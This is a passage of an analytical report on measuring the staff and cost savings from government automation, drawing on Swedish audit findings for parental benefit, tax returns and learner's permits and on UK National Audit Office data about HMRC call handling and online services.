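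If agencies count only the errors that come to light, the one that checks least will appear the most accurate. An agency can better estimate its error rate by drawing a random sample of automated decisions soon after the system makes them and having caseworkers decide those cases again. With 1,000 cases at 40 minutes each, this would take the invented office about 670 hours, less than 2 percent of the time it saved. If 20 of the 1,000 turned out wrong, the office could be reasonably confident that the true error rate lay between 1.1 and 2.9 percent, and could expect between 3,400 and 8,600 hours of rework if every error were eventually corrected. That range is wide, but it is much more useful than recording zero errors until appeals begin. When corrections do come in, the office should assign them to the year of the original decision, so that the time spent on rework is subtracted from that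 year's saving.

Caseworkers who recheck a sample of cases will miss an error if they use the same wrong income figure or the same mistaken reading of the law as the software. They need fresh evidence, for instance from an employer, and in some cases a lawyer who did not help write the rules.

### Freed time and money

The invented system frees 40,000 hours of case handling. At €50 an hour that time is worth €2 million, but freeing it does not by itself reduce the office's spending. HM Treasury's *The Government Efficiency Framework*, the UK finance ministry's rules for reporting savings, distinguishes "cash releasing" savings, which reduce spending directly, from non-cash-releasing ones, which do not, even when an analyst can put a price on them. In the framework's example, ten staff process 100 queries an hour, and a new IT system lets the same ten process 150. Users may well be better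 off, but the department still pays ten salaries. Managers decide whether to turn such a gain into money by cutting the budget and keeping output level, or to keep the budget and do more.

The reinvestment share depends heavily on this distinction. Suppose the office cuts posts worth 20,000 hours and keeps the other 20,000, using 2,000 of them for extra user help. Payroll falls by €1 million and the system costs €500,000 a year, so the budget saving is €500,000. The extra help, worth €100,000, is 5 percent of the freed time but 20 percent of the budget saving. If the office had cut no posts, its spending would have risen by the cost of the system, leaving no budget saving from which to calculate a share. The office could also inflate its share by counting the 5,000 hours of help it already gave, for a total of 7,000 hours, or 17.5 percent of the freed time. An agency reporting a reinvestment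 share therefore needs to specify whether it refers to hours or money, whether the saving is net of the system's cost, and how much help the agency gave before.

HM Treasury's criteria would exclude several of the false savings in this example. A saving must be net of costs and recur every year, and it must not push costs into later years, make outcomes worse or cause unplanned costs elsewhere in central or local government. The last condition would rule out much of the saving from shifting work to a municipal library, but it does not mention charities or families. Help that moves to them would count against the saving only if someone showed that performance or outcomes had suffered.

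### The smallest useful set

*The history of performance measurement on GOV.UK* records that in 2013 the UK made four indicators part of its standard for government services: digital take-up, user satisfaction, cost per transaction and completion rate. Completion rate gives a hint of unmet need, but none of the four shows how many hours people work. An agency that wanted to avoid the errors above could publish five sets of figures instead, from the year before automation onwards:

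1. The number of people who start an application, the number who get a decision, and how many decisions the system makes alone, for each type of case.
2. Staff hours for case handling, user help, checking and rework, including contractors and outside organisations that the agency pays. Case-handling hours should follow the same case types.
3. The error rate in a random sample of automated decisions, and the average time that a correction takes.
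4. The hours of help that users needed, divided into help from the agency, help from others and help that nobody gave, from a survey that includes people who gave up.
5. Actual spending on the service, including the system, with any change in accounting rules noted.

The first two indicators would come from case files and time records. An agency that does not record time continuously could record it for a few representative weeks a year. The samples and the survey cost extra. Failure demand and digital containment help an agency find out which letter or web page causes the calls, but it can keep them in its internal reports.

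For the invented office that stopped offering help, these figures would include 45,000 hours of case handling, no hours spent helping users, 5,000 hours of help needed and 10,000 people who gave up. Its cost per decision would still be the lowest of all the versions, at about €31.

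## Staff and costs before and after automation: audit evidence

In its 2020 audit, Riksrevisionen tried to find out whether Swedish agencies needed fewer people and less money after they automated their decisions. The auditors narrowed about 70 agencies with many cases to 20, and sent a questionnaire to the 14 that confirmed they had automated decision-making. Thirteen replied, and their rule-based systems made more than four-fifths of their decisions without a caseworker in 2019.

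The auditors asked each agency how its costs and staffing had changed over ten years, to compare the changes with the dates of automation. They discarded the answers because they were too uncertain and not comparable over time or between agencies. The remaining evidence was the agencies' own judgements. Ten of the thirteen said they had saved money, and nine said they had cut staff. All thirteen said they had moved resources to other work and that caseworkers could spend more time on complex cases.

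The answers probably have some basis, since four agencies did not report fewer staff and three did not report savings. But it is unclear what the agencies based them on if they could not produce usable figures for costs and staff over time. Ten agencies had compared the results of automation with benefits calculated in advance, and nine of those said they had already realised the benefits. In their three case studies, the auditors asked for documents supporting such statements and often got none.

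For the case studies, the auditors treated automation as efficient if either decision times or costs fell and the other did not rise. A service could therefore meet this test by shifting work to its users.

### Parental benefit

Parental benefit is the only one of the three services with cost figures from before automation, and the only one where the Swedish National Audit Office attributed lower costs to automation. The Social Insurance Agency spent 23 percent less on administering the benefit in 2019 than in 2013, the year before the system started. These costs include IT and overheads as well as staff. The number of caseworkers fell by 19 percent. The share of parents who got a decision within 30 days rose from 88 percent in 2013 to 94 percent in the year to August 2019.

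The 19 percent fall in staffing roughly matched the fall in the number of cases that reached a person. The automation rate doubled from 28 percent in 2014 to 56 percent in 2019, but the total number of decisions also grew. Caseworkers therefore dealt with about 1.87 million cases in 2014 (72 percent of 2.6 million) and 1.45 million in 2019 (44 percent of 3.3 million), which is 22 percent fewer.

The two percentages imply that staff time per manual case rose by only about 4 percent, which is less than one would expect given that the system handles the easy cases. This may be because caseworkers carry out only the steps that the system flags, so some manual cases take very little time. More parents also applied online (99 percent in 2019, compared with 89 percent in 2013), and the online form blocks some errors before they reach the agency.

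How closely the fall in staff matched the fall in cases depends on the starting point, though. Riksrevisionen dates the fall in the number of caseworkers from the introduction of automation in 2014. The agency may have counted them just before the launch, when caseworkers still made every decision. If so, and if there were about 2.6 million decisions in 2013 as well, their caseload fell by 44 percent by 2019, while the agency cut their number by less than half that percentage. Each remaining case would then have taken considerably more staff time than before, as we would expect from the case-mix effect.

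The costs raise a similar problem. If the cost per decision fell from 269 kronor in 2014 to 197 in 2019, the total cost fell by only 7 percent over that period, from about 700 million kronor to 650 million. Most of the 23 percent fall would then have come in the first year, when the system decided little more than a quarter of the cases. The agency introduced the system as part of a wider effort to become more cost-effective, and other measures in that effort may also have reduced costs.

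On the other hand, a 7 percent fall understates what the system did after 2014, because the agency made 27 percent more decisions in 2019. Without further automation, it would probably have needed more caseworkers. Automation seems to have saved a good deal of case handling in this service, but these figures are not enough to calculate a reliable amount. The agency told the auditors that the system had paid for itself in about a year and a half, but could not provide any documents to support this.

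### Income tax

The Tax Agency's system handled 89.7 percent of the 2019 income tax returns from individuals and sole traders without a caseworker. Work on these returns still took between 900 and 1,100 full-time equivalents.

About 340 of them, roughly a third, dealt with comments that taxpayers had written on the return and with completion errors, such as wrong sums or figures copied incorrectly from one form to another. The agency estimated that there were five times as many completion errors on paper as online. If that means errors per return, paper accounted for about half of the errors in 2019, when 17 percent of individuals did not file online. If it means the total number, paper accounted for five-sixths. Staff told the auditors that this work had already shrunk substantially as online filing grew from 69 percent in 2014. So a large part of the human work in this service has little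 to do with difficult tax questions, and better online filing could remove much of it.

The Tax Agency also uses AI for this work, but not to make decisions. An algorithm sorts the comments on online returns by subject and sends each one to a caseworker with the right knowledge. A caseworker always reviews the algorithm's output. The tool may save time distributing the comments, but it does not reduce the number that people have to read.

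The cost of handling individuals' returns halved between 2012 and 2019, from 1.3 billion to 650 million kronor. This fall cannot simply be credited to automation, because the agency had already automated the process in the 1980s and the automation rate only rose from 86.9 percent in 2015 to 89.7 percent in 2019. Over those four years, the number of returns that needed a caseworker fell by about 16 percent, while the cost fell by about 31 percent. Apart from the change in internal accounting, the auditors attribute the lower cost to the Tax Agency moving resources from checking individuals' returns to checking companies' returns.

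Staff hours and the cost per decision therefore fell at least partly because staff did less checking, even though the checks were still needed. The agency wrote in its annual report for 2019 that it had not been able to carry out enough checks against the highest risks among individuals, and its own analysts questioned that year whether its checks were credible.

### Learner's permits

In January 2010, Sweden's Transport Agency took over driving licences from the county administrative boards and automated learner's permits. A before-and-after comparison is impossible because these two large changes coincided and the agency has no separate figures for what the county boards spent on permits.

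Even for driving licences as a whole, two agencies reached different conclusions about whether the reform saved money. The government wanted it to save 50 million kronor a year. Statskontoret, the Swedish agency for public management, concluded in 2014 that costs had risen since the takeover. The Transport Agency later calculated that, after adjusting for changes in the number of cases, it had met the savings target from 2014 onwards. Both may be right, because an agency can spend more in total but still less than the same cases would have cost under the old arrangement.

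Between 2011, when the figures for permits start, and 2019, the number of cases rose by 32 percent and the total cost fell by 9 percent, so the cost per decision fell by 31 percent. Staffing stayed at around 70 full-time equivalents. The automation rate, which the agency has measured since 2012, was always above 50 percent and stood at 56 percent in 2019. Since this rate hardly changed, the number of cases that reached caseworkers must also have grown by roughly a third, and the same number of people handled them.

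Automation was in place throughout this period, so it does not easily explain why each caseworker handled more cases. Better online forms may have helped, and the software also dismissed a growing number of incomplete applications. But the licence department had queues and strained finances, so the staff may simply have been overworked. The department told the auditors that it had too few caseworkers to process all applications by hand. When the system had performance problems in spring 2019, more cases went to staff and long queues formed. Keeping only enough staff for normal operation saves an agency money, but leaves it short of caseworkers when the software fails.

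Together, the tax and permit figures show that the automation rate is a poor guide to staffing. The times below assume that each full-time equivalent works 1,500 hours a year.

| 2019 | Income tax | Learner's permits |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 6.7 million | 353,000 |
| Automation rate | 89.7% | 56% |
| Decisions that involved a caseworker | about 690,000 | about 155,000 |
| Full-time equivalents | 900–1,100 | about 70 |
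| Staff minutes per decision | 12–15 | 18 |
| Staff minutes per decision that involved a caseworker | 117–143 | 41 |

The times for income tax are slightly too high, because the staff figure includes work on sole traders' returns but the number of decisions excludes them. Caseworkers are involved in one tax decision in ten and more than four permit decisions in ten, but tax takes only a sixth to a third less staff time per decision than permits. Some tax cases are no doubt harder, and the Tax Agency also has staff who investigate returns with a high risk of error or fraud, while the Transport Agency makes no random or risk-based checks on permits.

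### Why cases still reach a caseworker

The automated systems pass refusals, unclear cases and cases involving complex rules to caseworkers. At the Transport Agency, a case also goes to a caseworker if the applicant appears in the police registers of crimes and suspects, or if the software cannot read a paper form. New guidance can also add work. In 2019, decisions on parental benefit took longer partly because the Social Insurance Agency had changed its guidance on how to establish the income on which the benefit depends.

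Permit refusals show how an agency's choices keep staff involved in decisions. The Transport Agency believed for years that it lacked legal authority to refuse a permit automatically. It considers that the 2018 law on public administration gives it this authority, but caseworkers still made every refusal in 2019. This may help applicants, because a caseworker can ask about a medical condition before refusing. People who are refused are also more likely to need an explanation than those who get a permit.

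The Transport Agency aimed to automate half of its driving licence cases, and permits had reached that level every year since it began measuring. The Social Insurance Agency had no formal target for parental benefit, but it planned for an automation rate of 54 percent because it thought this suited the mix of cases. By 2025 the actual rate was 73 percent. Many of the cases that went to caseworkers in 2019 therefore did so because nobody had yet built the checks to handle them, and the 54 percent figure was not a limit set by parents' circumstances.

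In 2026 the Swedish Social Insurance Inspectorate reported that agencies could automate more steps, but that the design of the rules, a shortage of reliable digital information and the upkeep of old IT systems hindered this. The inspectorate also warned that politicians might expect more automation than the agencies could deliver. The Social Insurance Agency (Försäkringskassan) had no objections to the report.

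Some caseworkers who handle parental benefit do not trust the software, so they redo work it has already done. The auditors did not measure how many hours this took.

The agency's instructions help explain this behaviour. A caseworker who suspects an error outside the steps flagged by the system is supposed to leave it and trust the system to stop the case again. This applies even to common errors that the system has no check for. Agency staff defended the approach because it makes caseworkers treat similar cases alike. Repeating the system's checks is wasteful if the software is right, but looking beyond the flagged steps could catch wrong payments that the software was not designed to find.

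### Savings from checks that nobody makes

None of the three agencies had found programming errors that led to wrong decisions in the services that Riksrevisionen examined, but they had not looked very hard. The Transport Agency stopped sampling fully automated permit decisions in 2018 because it had never found an error in them, and then relied on applicants or staff to notice problems. The Tax Agency did no quality reviews of fully automated decisions because it considered its tests of the IT systems sufficient. It does examine a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes missing, but excludes returns that people approve without changes.

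The Social Insurance Agency's checks on automated decisions weakened during the audit. Its internal control unit reviewed samples of these decisions until June 2020, then switched to reviewing manual ones. The agency planned to introduce targeted checks of automated decisions instead but had not done so by October. It also began checking 10,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases in September 2019 but had not finished six months after the planned completion date.

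In the questionnaire, twelve of the thirteen agencies said they had found wrong decisions in their automated processes. Most had found some through their own reviews, and nearly as many had heard about errors from the public or from caseworkers. The most common cause was an honest mistake by the applicant, which software tests cannot catch.

The Swedish National Audit Office concluded that agencies may too often have given manual checks too low a priority. The reported savings in all three services are probably too high, because the services did less checking than the auditors thought necessary. The audit contains no estimate of what adequate checking would cost.

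The Social Insurance Agency used a machine-learning model to select people for fraud investigations, but suspended it after the data protection authority intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. An agency that gives up such a model has to select cases another way, perhaps at random, and investigators may then need to go through more files to find the same number of wrong payments.

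### More automation and more staff in 2025

Försäkringskassan's latest annual report extends the series for parental benefit. It also covers temporary parental benefit, which pays parents who stay at home with a sick child and which the agency automated in 2006. The number of decisions that involved a caseworker is calculated from the automation rate; the other figures are the agency's.

| | Parental benefit, 2024 | Parental benefit, 2025 | Temporary parental benefit, 2024 | Temporary parental benefit, 2025 |
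|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 3.02 million | 2.99 million | 4.64 million | 4.23 million |
| Automation rate | 69% | 73% | 71% | 70% |
| Decisions that involved a caseworker | 0.94 million | 0.81 million | 1.35 million | 1.27 million |
| Administrative cost, million kronor | 567 | 613 | 622 | 695 |
| Cost per decision, kronor | 188 | 205 | 134 | 164 |
| Change in full-time equivalents | | +8% | | +10% |

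In 2025, staffing for parental benefit no longer followed the number of manual cases. The agency improved its automatic checks, and about 14 percent fewer cases reached a caseworker than the year before. But the number of full-time equivalents rose by 8 percent, so the number of these cases handled per full-time equivalent fell by about a fifth. The queue also grew, from about 48,700 to 52,100 cases.

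Försäkringskassan attributes the rise in cost per decision to large-scale hiring after a year with too few staff. It filled more than 3,400 posts across all its benefits in 2025, about 2,350 of them with people from outside the agency. Experienced caseworkers spent time training the new ones, who had not yet reached full speed. The agency also spent money on adapting to new laws, developing automatic checks and preparing a new case-handling system. If this explanation is right, the cost per decision should fall again as the new staff gain experience. A single year is too little evidence to conclude that automation has stopped saving labour, and not all the savings of 2024 can be credited to the software, because the agency was short of people that year.

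For several years, the agency's IT development for temporary parental benefit has deliberately put reducing wrong payments ahead of raising the share of automated decisions. The agency now selects more applications for checks before payment, which the system cannot decide alone, and it has trained more caseworkers to make these checks. The automation rate fell, and the average decision time rose from seven days to ten.

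The cost per decision rose by 23 percent in one year. Nearly half of the increase came from the agency making fewer decisions, and the rest from higher spending. The change is roughly what the 2020 auditors had asked for in parental benefit, although the service got worse by the usual indicators. The higher cost may be worthwhile if the checks prevent enough wrong payments, but neither the automation rate nor the cost per decision measures whether they do.

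Over a longer period, the cost of administering parental benefit seems to have fallen much less than the amount of manual work. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of cases that reached a caseworker fell by about 44 percent. The total administrative cost fell from about 650 to 613 million kronor, or 6 percent, and the cost per decision rose from 197 to 205 kronor. Wages and prices also rose, so the real saving was larger than 6 percent, though probably well short of 44. In 2021 the agency changed how it divides shared IT costs among its benefits, which makes a precise comparison impossible.

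### What before-and-after figures can prove

Even without a comparison over time, a staff count of around 1,000 full-time equivalents on a tax process with an automation rate of 90 percent would show that automation has not made people unnecessary there. A before-and-after comparison can also disprove a strong prediction. By 2019, the Social Insurance Agency employed fewer caseworkers for parental benefit while making more decisions, which disproves the prediction that it would need more caseworkers by then.

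It is much harder to prove that automation caused a change. That requires knowing how many staff the agency would have employed without the new system. Comparing two years is enough only if nothing else important changed, but in the Swedish cases parents moved to online applications, the Tax Agency shifted staff to company returns, and driving licences went to a new agency. Comparing parental benefit with a benefit that the same agency did not automate in 2014 would have helped. A budget cut or a general drive for efficiency would probably have affected both, so a larger fall in staff on parental benefit would have been better evidence that the software caused it.

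The result can also depend on which year counts as "before". The Social Insurance Agency moved housing allowance, a benefit for families and young people with low incomes, to a new case-handling system between spring 2024 and the end of 2025. Temporary routines slowed staff down during the change. The cost per decision was 1,019 kronor in 2023, 1,253 in 2024 and 1,033 in 2025. The new system appears to have cut the cost by 18 percent if 2024 is the baseline, but the cost was slightly higher in 2025 than in 2023. The agency also temporarily dropped some time-consuming checks to shorten the queues, so some of the decisions in these figures involved less work than usual.

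Records of rework can change in the same way. Since September 2024, the Social Insurance Agency has registered reassessments of wrongly paid parental benefit as repayment cases. Requests for reassessment under parental benefit fell by about 30 percent in 2025, partly because of this change. Someone still has to handle these requests, but a reader who looked only at the parental benefit figures might think the work had disappeared.

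Many agencies have no baseline measurements. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Central government strategic digitalisation projects* (2025) draws on data about 1,094 projects that 136 agencies ran between 2013 and 2024, with a combined budget of about 40 billion kronor. The projects were of many kinds, and the audit did not single out automated decisions. A clear majority of the agencies had not worked systematically to secure the benefits they expected. Often they had not measured the situation beforehand, estimated the new system's running costs or checked afterwards what they had gained. Many lacked the resources or procedures to do so.

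This gives a less favourable picture than the 2020 survey, in which twelve of thirteen agencies said they had calculated the benefits in advance. The thirteen were mostly large agencies with long experience of automation, and may have been better at calculating benefits than other agencies. But they were describing their own work, and the case studies had already shown that such calculations were sometimes missing.

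About half of the 1,094 projects exceeded their budget, their schedule or both, usually by a wide margin. Of the 722 completed projects, at least 120 did not fully achieve their purpose, and agencies abandoned 31 of these without the intended result, at a cost of 1.6 billion kronor. The number that fell short is probably higher, because agencies never evaluated most of their projects. A forecast of savings from automation should therefore allow for the chance that the system arrives late, costs more than planned or never works. Until the system works, staff have to keep handling cases the old way.

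A shortage of IT skills affected a third of the projects, and some agencies had to bring in consultants at short notice. A count of caseworkers does not include these consultants, so an agency that reports only how many caseworkers it has cut can leave out some of the labour that replaced them. A full account of its costs should include the consultants' pay.

The auditors recommended that the government require agencies to plan for and follow up the benefits of their digital projects in a structured way. In its reply to parliament, *Riksrevisionens rapport om statliga strategiska digitaliseringsprojekt* (Regeringen, 2025), the government welcomed the audit but only partly agreed with it.

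## Calls and online services: evidence from contact records

The Swedish auditors mostly counted caseworkers, so their figures cover little of the help that users need. Telephone records cover some of the rest. If people can check a tax code or claim a benefit online, fewer of them should need to phone the agency.

The best-documented case is HMRC, which collects the UK's taxes and pays Child Benefit. The National Audit Office examined its customer service in May 2024. HMRC's automation consists mainly of online accounts, forms, an app and recorded telephone messages. People used the accounts and the app 62 million times in 2016-17 and 199 million times in 2022-23.

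### Fewer calls but longer ones

The auditors' figures for 2023-24 cover eleven months, scaled up to a full year.

| | 2019-20 | 2022-23 | 2023-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received, million | 45.4 | 38.3 | 36.5 |
| Answered by an adviser | 26.3 | 20.5 | 16.3 |
| Deflected by a recorded message | 11.0 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| Caller hung up in the queue | 3.3 | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| Caller heard a "busy" message | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
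| Adviser time per answered call | 11 min 24 s | 13 min 48 s | 15 min 4 s |
| Total adviser time, million hours | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.1 |

Between 2019-20 and 2022-23, advisers answered 22 percent fewer calls, but each call took 21 percent longer. Multiplying the two changes gives the change in total adviser time:

0.78 × 1.21 = 0.94

Advisers therefore spent only 6 percent less time on calls. Counting only answered calls would have overestimated the fall in work almost fourfold.

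The National Audit Office gives three possible reasons for the longer calls. People may now resolve simple questions online and call only with harder ones, advisers may have become less efficient, or callers may raise more issues once they finally get through.

The first reason probably cannot explain the whole increase. Advisers answered 5.8 million fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20 and spent about 17 million fewer minutes on them. If the remaining calls took as long as before, the calls that disappeared must have averaged only about three minutes each, including the adviser's notes. A request for a National Insurance number might be that short, but many of the calls that disappeared were about something else.

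Tax credits, which HMRC was handing over to the Department for Work and Pensions, accounted for about half of the fall in answered calls. Advisers answered 4.6 million tax credit calls in 2019-20 and 1.6 million in 2022-23, according to a Treasury answer to a parliamentary question on the website Parallel Parliament. Excluding tax credits, the number of answered calls fell by 13 percent rather than 22 percent. Those callers may now be phoning the other department, in which case the work has moved within government.

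On the other hand, the number of income taxpayers HMRC had to serve rose by 10 percent over the same three years, and the number paying higher rates rose by 38 percent. Without online services, calls about tax might have increased.

### Few staff savings

HMRC expected the move online to let it employ fewer customer service staff. Its frontline workforce fell by 9 percent between 2019-20 and 2023-24, from about 20,000 full-time equivalents to 18,200. Most of the reduction was in the directorate for benefits and credits, because of the transfer of tax credits. In personal tax, the largest customer service directorate, staffing fell by only 4 percent.

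HMRC's permanent frontline staff fell by 16 percent, but temporary and fixed-term workers filled part of the gap. Counting only permanent posts would therefore have exaggerated the saving. In 2023-24 HMRC spent an extra £36 million on about 1,000 temporary staff, and took £20 million of that from its budget for transforming services.

HMRC agreed to save £75 million a year in customer service by 2024-25, and later raised the target to £149 million. By 2023-24 it had saved £53 million, of which at most £33 million would recur every year. In January 2024 it estimated that, without further changes, it would need 4,150 more staff than it could afford to meet its targets for calls and letters. Even if all its planned improvements worked, it would be about 950 staff short.

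### Callers who never reached an adviser

The number of answered calls depends on how many advisers are available as well as on how many people want to speak to one. HMRC callers' average wait rose from five minutes in 2018-19 to nearly 23 minutes in the first eleven months of 2023-24. The National Audit Office calculated that callers and their accountants waited a total of 3.2 million hours in 2019-20 and 7.0 million in 2022-23. By 2022-23, callers were spending more time on hold than advisers were spending on their calls. Over those years, HMRC saved about 0.3 million adviser hours, while total waiting time rose by 3.8 million hours.

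HMRC also deflected calls by playing a recorded message that directed callers to an online service. At first, callers could stay on the line after the message, but HMRC later began to end some calls when it believed the caller could find the answer online. It also cut people off after 70 minutes of waiting, which happened to 6,875 callers in 2022-23 and 43,690 in the next eleven months.

Judging by the table, deflection mattered more in some years than in others. Up to 2022-23, calls received and deflected calls both fell, so people were ringing less, partly because of the tax credit transfer. The following year, calls received fell by only 1.8 million, while answered calls fell by 4.2 million and deflected calls rose by 2.8 million. Most of that year's drop in adviser hours probably came from HMRC answering a smaller share of calls.

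HMRC did not know how many deflected callers solved their problem online. Only 28 percent of callers who heard a deflection message were satisfied, compared with 63 percent of those who spoke to an adviser. In a 2022 survey of people who had used both the telephone and online services, 69 percent said they had rung because they could not resolve their issue online, so sending them back to the website would not have helped many of them.

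In summer 2023 HMRC closed its helpline for Self Assessment, the system under which people file their own tax returns, and moved 350 staff to other work for three months. It concluded that more people had used online services and that returns and payments had not suffered. But it judged the effect on customers from surveys of people who had used other channels, and satisfaction in those surveys fell. It did not find out what happened to people who could not get help. HMRC also expected the closure to improve its main telephone statistic, because fewer people would try to reach an adviser and it could answer a larger share of them. It announced further closures in March 2024 and withdrew them a day later after criticism.

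### Calls that HMRC causes itself

HMRC estimated that failure demand made up 65 percent of calls in 2018-19 and 72 percent in 2023-24. But the number of failure-demand calls probably fell, from about 29.5 million in 2019-20 (if the 65 percent share still applied that year) to about 26 million in 2023-24.

That is still a lot of avoidable contact. At least 13 percent of all calls came from people asking about progress, and HMRC transferred 9 percent because they had reached the wrong team. A faster process or a page showing an application's progress could prevent many of these calls without an adviser or a chatbot. HMRC had no target for reducing them and did not know how much they cost or how much staff time they took up.

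Some of these calls are useful, though. In Parallel Parliament's *Revenue and Customs* (2025), the Treasury minister Lord Livermore points out that HMRC counts a call as failure demand even if the caller could only "theoretically" have found the answer in online guidance. He considers such calls essential to helping people pay the right tax. An agency that tried to eliminate all failure demand could therefore deny people help they need.

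HMRC separately estimated that callers could have dealt with 66 percent of calls online in 2023-24, but this estimate also did not account for whether those callers were able to use the online service.

### People who need help to go online

HMRC estimates that about 20 percent of its customers, or 7 million people, could need help using its online services. Only 1 to 2 percent had not used the internet in the previous three months, so most of the 7 million have internet access and need some other kind of help.

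Some of them ring the Online Services Helpline, which gives technical support. According to figures on Parallel Parliament, its advisers answered 1.07 million calls in 2016-17, 636,000 in 2019-20 and 780,000 in 2022-23. The 23 percent increase after 2019-20 suggests that the move online created new work. Over the full six years, however, online visits tripled and answered calls fell from about 17 per thousand visits to four. People may need help mostly when they first use a service, and HMRC also improved its services over that period. Answered calls rose again to 978,000 in 2023-24, when HMRC sent callers from the closed Self Assessment line to the helpline.

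People whose health or circumstances make it hard to deal with HMRC can get help from its Extra Support team. The team's permanent staff fell from 144 in 2021-22 to 117 in 2022-23, and its contacts fell from 83,000 to 72,000. HMRC checked how well its advisers identified people to refer, but it did not collate the results, so it did not know whether fewer people needed the team or fewer reached it. HMRC's specialist teams supported about 210,000 people in 2025-26, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). That figure may include kinds of support that the earlier ones left out, but it makes a large fall in need look unlikely.

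### When staff left before demand fell

HMRC had already cut staff too early once. The National Audit Office reported in 2016 that HMRC had reduced its personal tax staff from 26,000 to 15,000 between 2010-11 and 2014-15. HMRC planned to automate more of PAYE, the system through which employers deduct income tax from wages, and to move people to cheaper online services. In 2013-14 it brought in an automated phone system and a paperless version of Self Assessment, but people wanted at least as much advice by phone as before. It still let 5,600 staff go the next year to stay within its budget.

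Average waits tripled in the first seven months of 2015-16 and reached 47 minutes for Self Assessment callers in one deadline week. HMRC moved staff from maintaining PAYE records to answering calls. Unresolved discrepancies in those records rose from 2.4 million to 4.6 million in a year, and many of them meant someone might have paid the wrong tax. HMRC recruited 2,400 people for the helpline in autumn 2015, and the wait fell to five minutes in the next deadline week, in January.

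The auditors estimated that between 2012-13 and 2015-16, callers' costs rose by £4 for every £1 that HMRC saved on answering calls. This is an unusually direct measurement of work shifted from HMRC to callers, although it covers only the value of callers' own time and their telephone charges.

Some of the staff savings were real. HMRC maintained or improved its service until 2013-14, when it had already cut about 5,400 of the 11,000 posts. Even after the emergency recruitment, personal tax probably had several thousand fewer staff than in 2010-11. Service collapsed only after the last large cut, which HMRC made before it knew whether callers would use the new services. In 2024 the National Audit Office again advised HMRC to give new services time to become established and see what difference they make before adjusting staff numbers.

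### What HMRC's online services achieved

In the first eleven months of 2023-24, 83 percent of surveyed users of HMRC's online services were satisfied with them. 88 percent of online users said they had achieved what they needed that day, compared with 71 percent of callers whom an adviser helped. Online users tend to have simpler tasks, and only about 5 percent of users answer the satisfaction survey, so these figures cannot show that a website would have served the callers better. But they make it hard to argue that the online services simply do not work.

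There is also some evidence that people needed to call less even before long waits could have deterred them. Excluding tax credits, the number of calls that advisers answered or callers abandoned on the main helplines fell 7 percent, from 22.3 million in 2016-17 to 20.7 million in 2018-19. The average wait was still only about five minutes at the end of that period. HMRC may have been deflecting more calls by then, so the real fall in demand could be smaller.

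The National Audit Office cites the digital Child Benefit service as an example of good practice. HMRC introduced it in 2023 to replace a largely paper process, and it cost £6 million to develop. The average time from application to payment fell from about 20 days to three in the simplest cases. Managers with experience of Child Benefit led the work and designed the service for complex cases first, assuming it would then also handle simple ones. The service sends applicants progress updates by text message. HMRC reports that parents made 79 percent of claims online between June 2023 and March 2024, and 83 percent in 2024-25.

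The service clearly reduced paperwork, but its effect on calls is less clear. The number of people who tried to reach an adviser on the Child Benefit helpline, including those who hung up, fell by 22 percent between 2022-23 and 2024-25. Over the same two years, attempts fell by 24 percent on the PAYE helpline and 20 percent on the National Insurance helpline. Deflection and other online improvements affected all three, and many Child Benefit callers already receive the benefit and do not need a new claim form. The call figures alone therefore do not indicate that the new service reduced calls more than HMRC's other measures did.

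HMRC's new system for value added tax (VAT) shows why faster processing may not stop people ringing. It pays about 95 percent of repayments automatically and handles many registrations without staff. But businesses cannot track a registration online, and HMRC's teams still received many calls and letters about progress.

### Better service in 2025 and 2026

HMRC's telephone service has since improved. The average wait fell from 18 minutes 38 seconds in 2024-25 to 12 minutes 35 seconds in 2025-26, according to HMRC's annual report. Advisers answered 85.1 percent of callers who asked to speak to one, which met the target for the first time since 2017-18. HMRC received 29.1 million calls, 13 percent fewer than in 2024-25, according to *Opinions mixed on HMRC performance for 2025/26* (2026), an article from the accountancy body ICAEW.

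Online use also kept growing. HMRC reports about 241 million sessions on the accounts and the app in nine months of 2025. Automated and online channels handled 78.0 percent of all interactions in 2025-26, up from 73.2 percent two years earlier. Of the people who used the app or a personal tax account, 97.4 percent did not phone within seven days, compared with 93.8 percent in 2022-23.

HMRC says its telephone service improved because people had less need to ring and because it had extra money for advisers. The extra money was probably more important at first. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Answers More Calls, Lags in Written Responses* (2025) reports that HMRC answered 57.5 percent of people who wanted an adviser in April to June 2024, and 83.7 percent a year later. Between those periods, HMRC hired 1,500 people with £51 million of new funding, according to the accountancy firm UHY. The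 share of online interactions rose far too slowly to explain this improvement. When more callers get through the first time, fewer have to ring again, so the new advisers may also have caused part of the later fall in calls.

The most recent figures, which HMRC (2026) published in September, make it possible to estimate how much work the advisers now do. From April to July 2026, they answered 5.64 million calls and spent an average of 16 minutes 51 seconds on each:

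5.64 million × 16.85 minutes ÷ 60 = 1.58 million hours

At that pace, advisers would spend about 4.75 million hours on calls in a full year. This is a rough figure because it assumes that the other eight months are similar and that HMRC still measures handling time the same way. It is still more than the 4.1 million hours of 2023-24, even though HMRC now receives fewer calls. Much of the fall in adviser hours in 2023-24 therefore probably reflected unmet need, and the hours rose again when HMRC hired people to answer. HMRC receives over a third fewer calls than in 2019-20, but its advisers seem to spend only about 5 percent less time on calls in total.

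The longer calls remain unexplained. HMRC still believes that its online services or guidance could have resolved around two-thirds of the calls that advisers handled in 2025-26, about the same share as two years earlier. If people had been resolving the easy questions online and calling about the hard ones, that share should have fallen. Either the calls have not become much harder, or HMRC's categories don't capture what makes them hard for the caller.

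Getting through does not always solve the problem either. In a six-week study that ICAEW and the Chartered Institute of Taxation published in December 2024, tax agents who reached HMRC fully resolved their query in only 34 percent of cases. Agents often have difficult cases, so the rate for the general public is probably higher. In HMRC's survey between April and July 2026, 62 percent of callers said they had achieved what they needed that day, compared with 87 percent of online users.

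Savings have come more slowly than improvements in service. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2024-25 Overview* (November 2025) concluded that HMRC had not yet achieved the efficiencies it expected from its online services. The government still expects HMRC as a whole to save £886 million a year by 2028-29, partly by making 90 percent of interactions digital by 2029-30.

### Chatbots and automated telephone lines

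When software handles a call or question without a human, the agency usually records that the contact ended but often does not know whether the person got an answer.

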